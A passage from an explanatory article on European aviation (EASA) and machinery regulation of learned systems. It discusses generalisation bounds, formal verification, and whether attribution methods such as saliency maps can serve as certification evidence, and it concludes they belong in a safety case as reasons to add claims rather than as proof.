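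The bound on new data is harder to provide. EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a family of models is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error in training and the error in operation is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of training examples. For a VC dimension of one million and ten million images, the bound is about 0.55, so a network with a 2% training error could have an error of 57% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks. It suggests using bounds from a large, separate test set in the meantime. The 3/*n* bound for the braking robot is a simple example of these.

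### Simulation and formal methods

EASA prefers real test data, supplemented with synthetic data for cases such as flight beyond the aircraft's normal limits. It relies on established aviation methods to verify the learned component within the complete system. That verification would presumably include closed-loop runs like those that exposed the shadow problem.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations, meaning checks around particular inputs. It also suggests using them to find misleading inputs, which engineers can add to the training data.

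EASA expects the conversion to onboard software to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. For example, if the onboard computer stores numbers in a different format, engineers might prove that the converted network's steering angle never differs from the original's by more than 0.1 degrees. This proof does not need a formula for the aircraft's true position because it only compares two networks.

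### Which objectives attribution can help to meet

EXP-03 is the objective that attribution comes closest to meeting on its own. It requires the applicant to document explanation methods that satisfy the needs the applicant has identified. These needs include a stronger link between inputs and outputs, detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps as a possible method for explaining single outputs, though it describes its list of methods as illustrative. A saliency map can contribute to the first two needs, but it can't establish the absence of unintended behaviour because it explains only the outputs that someone has chosen to examine.

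| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What attribution can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | Confirm that the domain and the data sets are appropriate | Suggest a condition missing from the domain |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data | No evidence of performance, but possible causes of errors |
| LM-12 and LM-13 | Verify stability and robustness | Suggest disturbances to test |
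| IMP-06 | Show that conversion preserves the network's properties | A rough comparison of the two networks |
| EXP-03 | Document methods that meet the explanation needs | A documented method for single outputs |
| EXP-12 | Give users explanations that help them judge a decision | The weight of each factor |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanations for users are valid | Nothing on its own, since the attribution itself needs checking |

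EXP-17 is the most demanding of these for attribution, and EASA suggests no way to demonstrate compliance with it. EASA lists the weight given to each factor in a decision as an example of useful information for a pilot, and integrated gradients and Shapley values try to measure this. But the braking robot's scores changed with the baseline, so a pilot would also need to know what the situation was being compared with. In an emergency, the pilot may have no time to read an explanation, and EASA accepts that some explanations should come afterwards.

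A fully autonomous robot has no user in this sense, so the objectives about explanations for users would not apply. EASA still expects explanations for developers and investigators at every level of autonomy. Recorded inputs could be particularly useful after an accident. If the company had kept the same version of the network, investigators could choose a baseline with the failure in mind and recompute the attributions.

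The explanation evidence may also become outdated. If a company moves an approved network to a different airport, EXP-03 and the testing objectives apply again, because new surroundings can cause trouble for a network, as new banners and fencing did for PilotNet.

For a network adapted from an existing model, EASA wants the applicant to identify functions of the original model that the new system does not use and to prepare to deactivate them. That would be difficult for a vision-language-action model because the same weights serve many tasks.

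### Machinery and the AI Act

EASA's objectives do not apply to factory or warehouse robots. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, covers some machines with self-evolving safety functions. A learned function that stops an arm when a person approaches is clearly related to safety, but one that chooses how to grasp a bowl may not be. Manufacturers need to consult the regulation for its requirements on risk assessment, records, third-party assessment and any explanation of the machine's behaviour.

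Whether a machine is "self-evolving" matters for attribution. EASA's approach assumes that a network stays fixed between approved updates. If a machine kept learning after delivery, its earlier heatmaps, test results and proofs would describe a previous version, so the manufacturer would need to limit what could change or repeat the checks.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. NPA 2025-07 responds to these requirements, which take effect in aviation through changes to aviation law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed amending both the AI Act and the main aviation regulation in November 2025, so companies planning a product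 should check the dates in the current legal text.

### Whether regulators should require attribution

The main reason to require attribution is that a coverage argument includes only the conditions someone has listed. EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background in an image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the network.

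Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers list lighting, distance and walking speed as conditions, but not clothing. They could cover every combination of those conditions using only images of people in orange vests, and the robot could pass all the tests. If a heatmap highlighted the vests, the engineers would have a reason to add clothing to the list and repeat the tests. This would fit into the existing approval process, since EASA already requires the domain to be reassessed under DM-08.

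The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This position supports requiring explanations in general, but not heatmaps in particular. An explanation that is easy to understand but wrong could mislead a pilot who wants to know why a system acted.

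The main objection is that there is no accepted measure of an attribution's accuracy and no set pass mark. In the hand X-ray experiment, heatmaps highlighted a text tag even for networks that ignored it. The estimators in the navigation audit disagreed so much that a company could have chosen the one most favourable to its model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which also makes a universal pass mark unlikely.

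The lack of a universal pass mark would not by itself rule out attribution as evidence, because EASA lets applicants define acceptable levels for other measures, such as a network's stability under sensor noise, where the right level depends on the use. Engineers can directly measure how much noise changes a steering angle, but they usually have no true attribution to compare a heatmap with. A company that set its own pass mark for heatmaps therefore could not show that passing meant the explanation was right.

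A reasonable compromise would be to require a procedure for following up on attributions rather than a particular score. EASA advises applicants to set requirements before choosing methods to assess data, to avoid confirmation bias and justification after the fact. The same advice would suit attribution. Before seeing any heatmaps, the company would choose the method, the baseline and a sample of images from both failed and successful runs. It would then run an intervention test on every unexpected cue and report all the results.

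EASA suggests that an AI-based tool for companies may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but that it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on those outputs without such verification. Under this principle, attribution software that only suggests tests would need less scrutiny than software whose heatmaps serve as evidence of safety.

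Attribution therefore belongs in a safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, as a reason to include a claim rather than as evidence for it. For a taxiing aircraft, one claim might be that the aircraft's shadow never changes the estimated distance by more than 0.3 metres. The evidence would be pairs of simulated images with and without the shadow, checked against real images, and closed-loop runs showing that the aircraft can tolerate an error of that size. A heatmap that highlighted the shadow would be the reason for including the claim. If the heatmap was wrong, the company would only have run some extra tests. A heatmap that did not highlight the shadow would be a poor reason to skip those tests.
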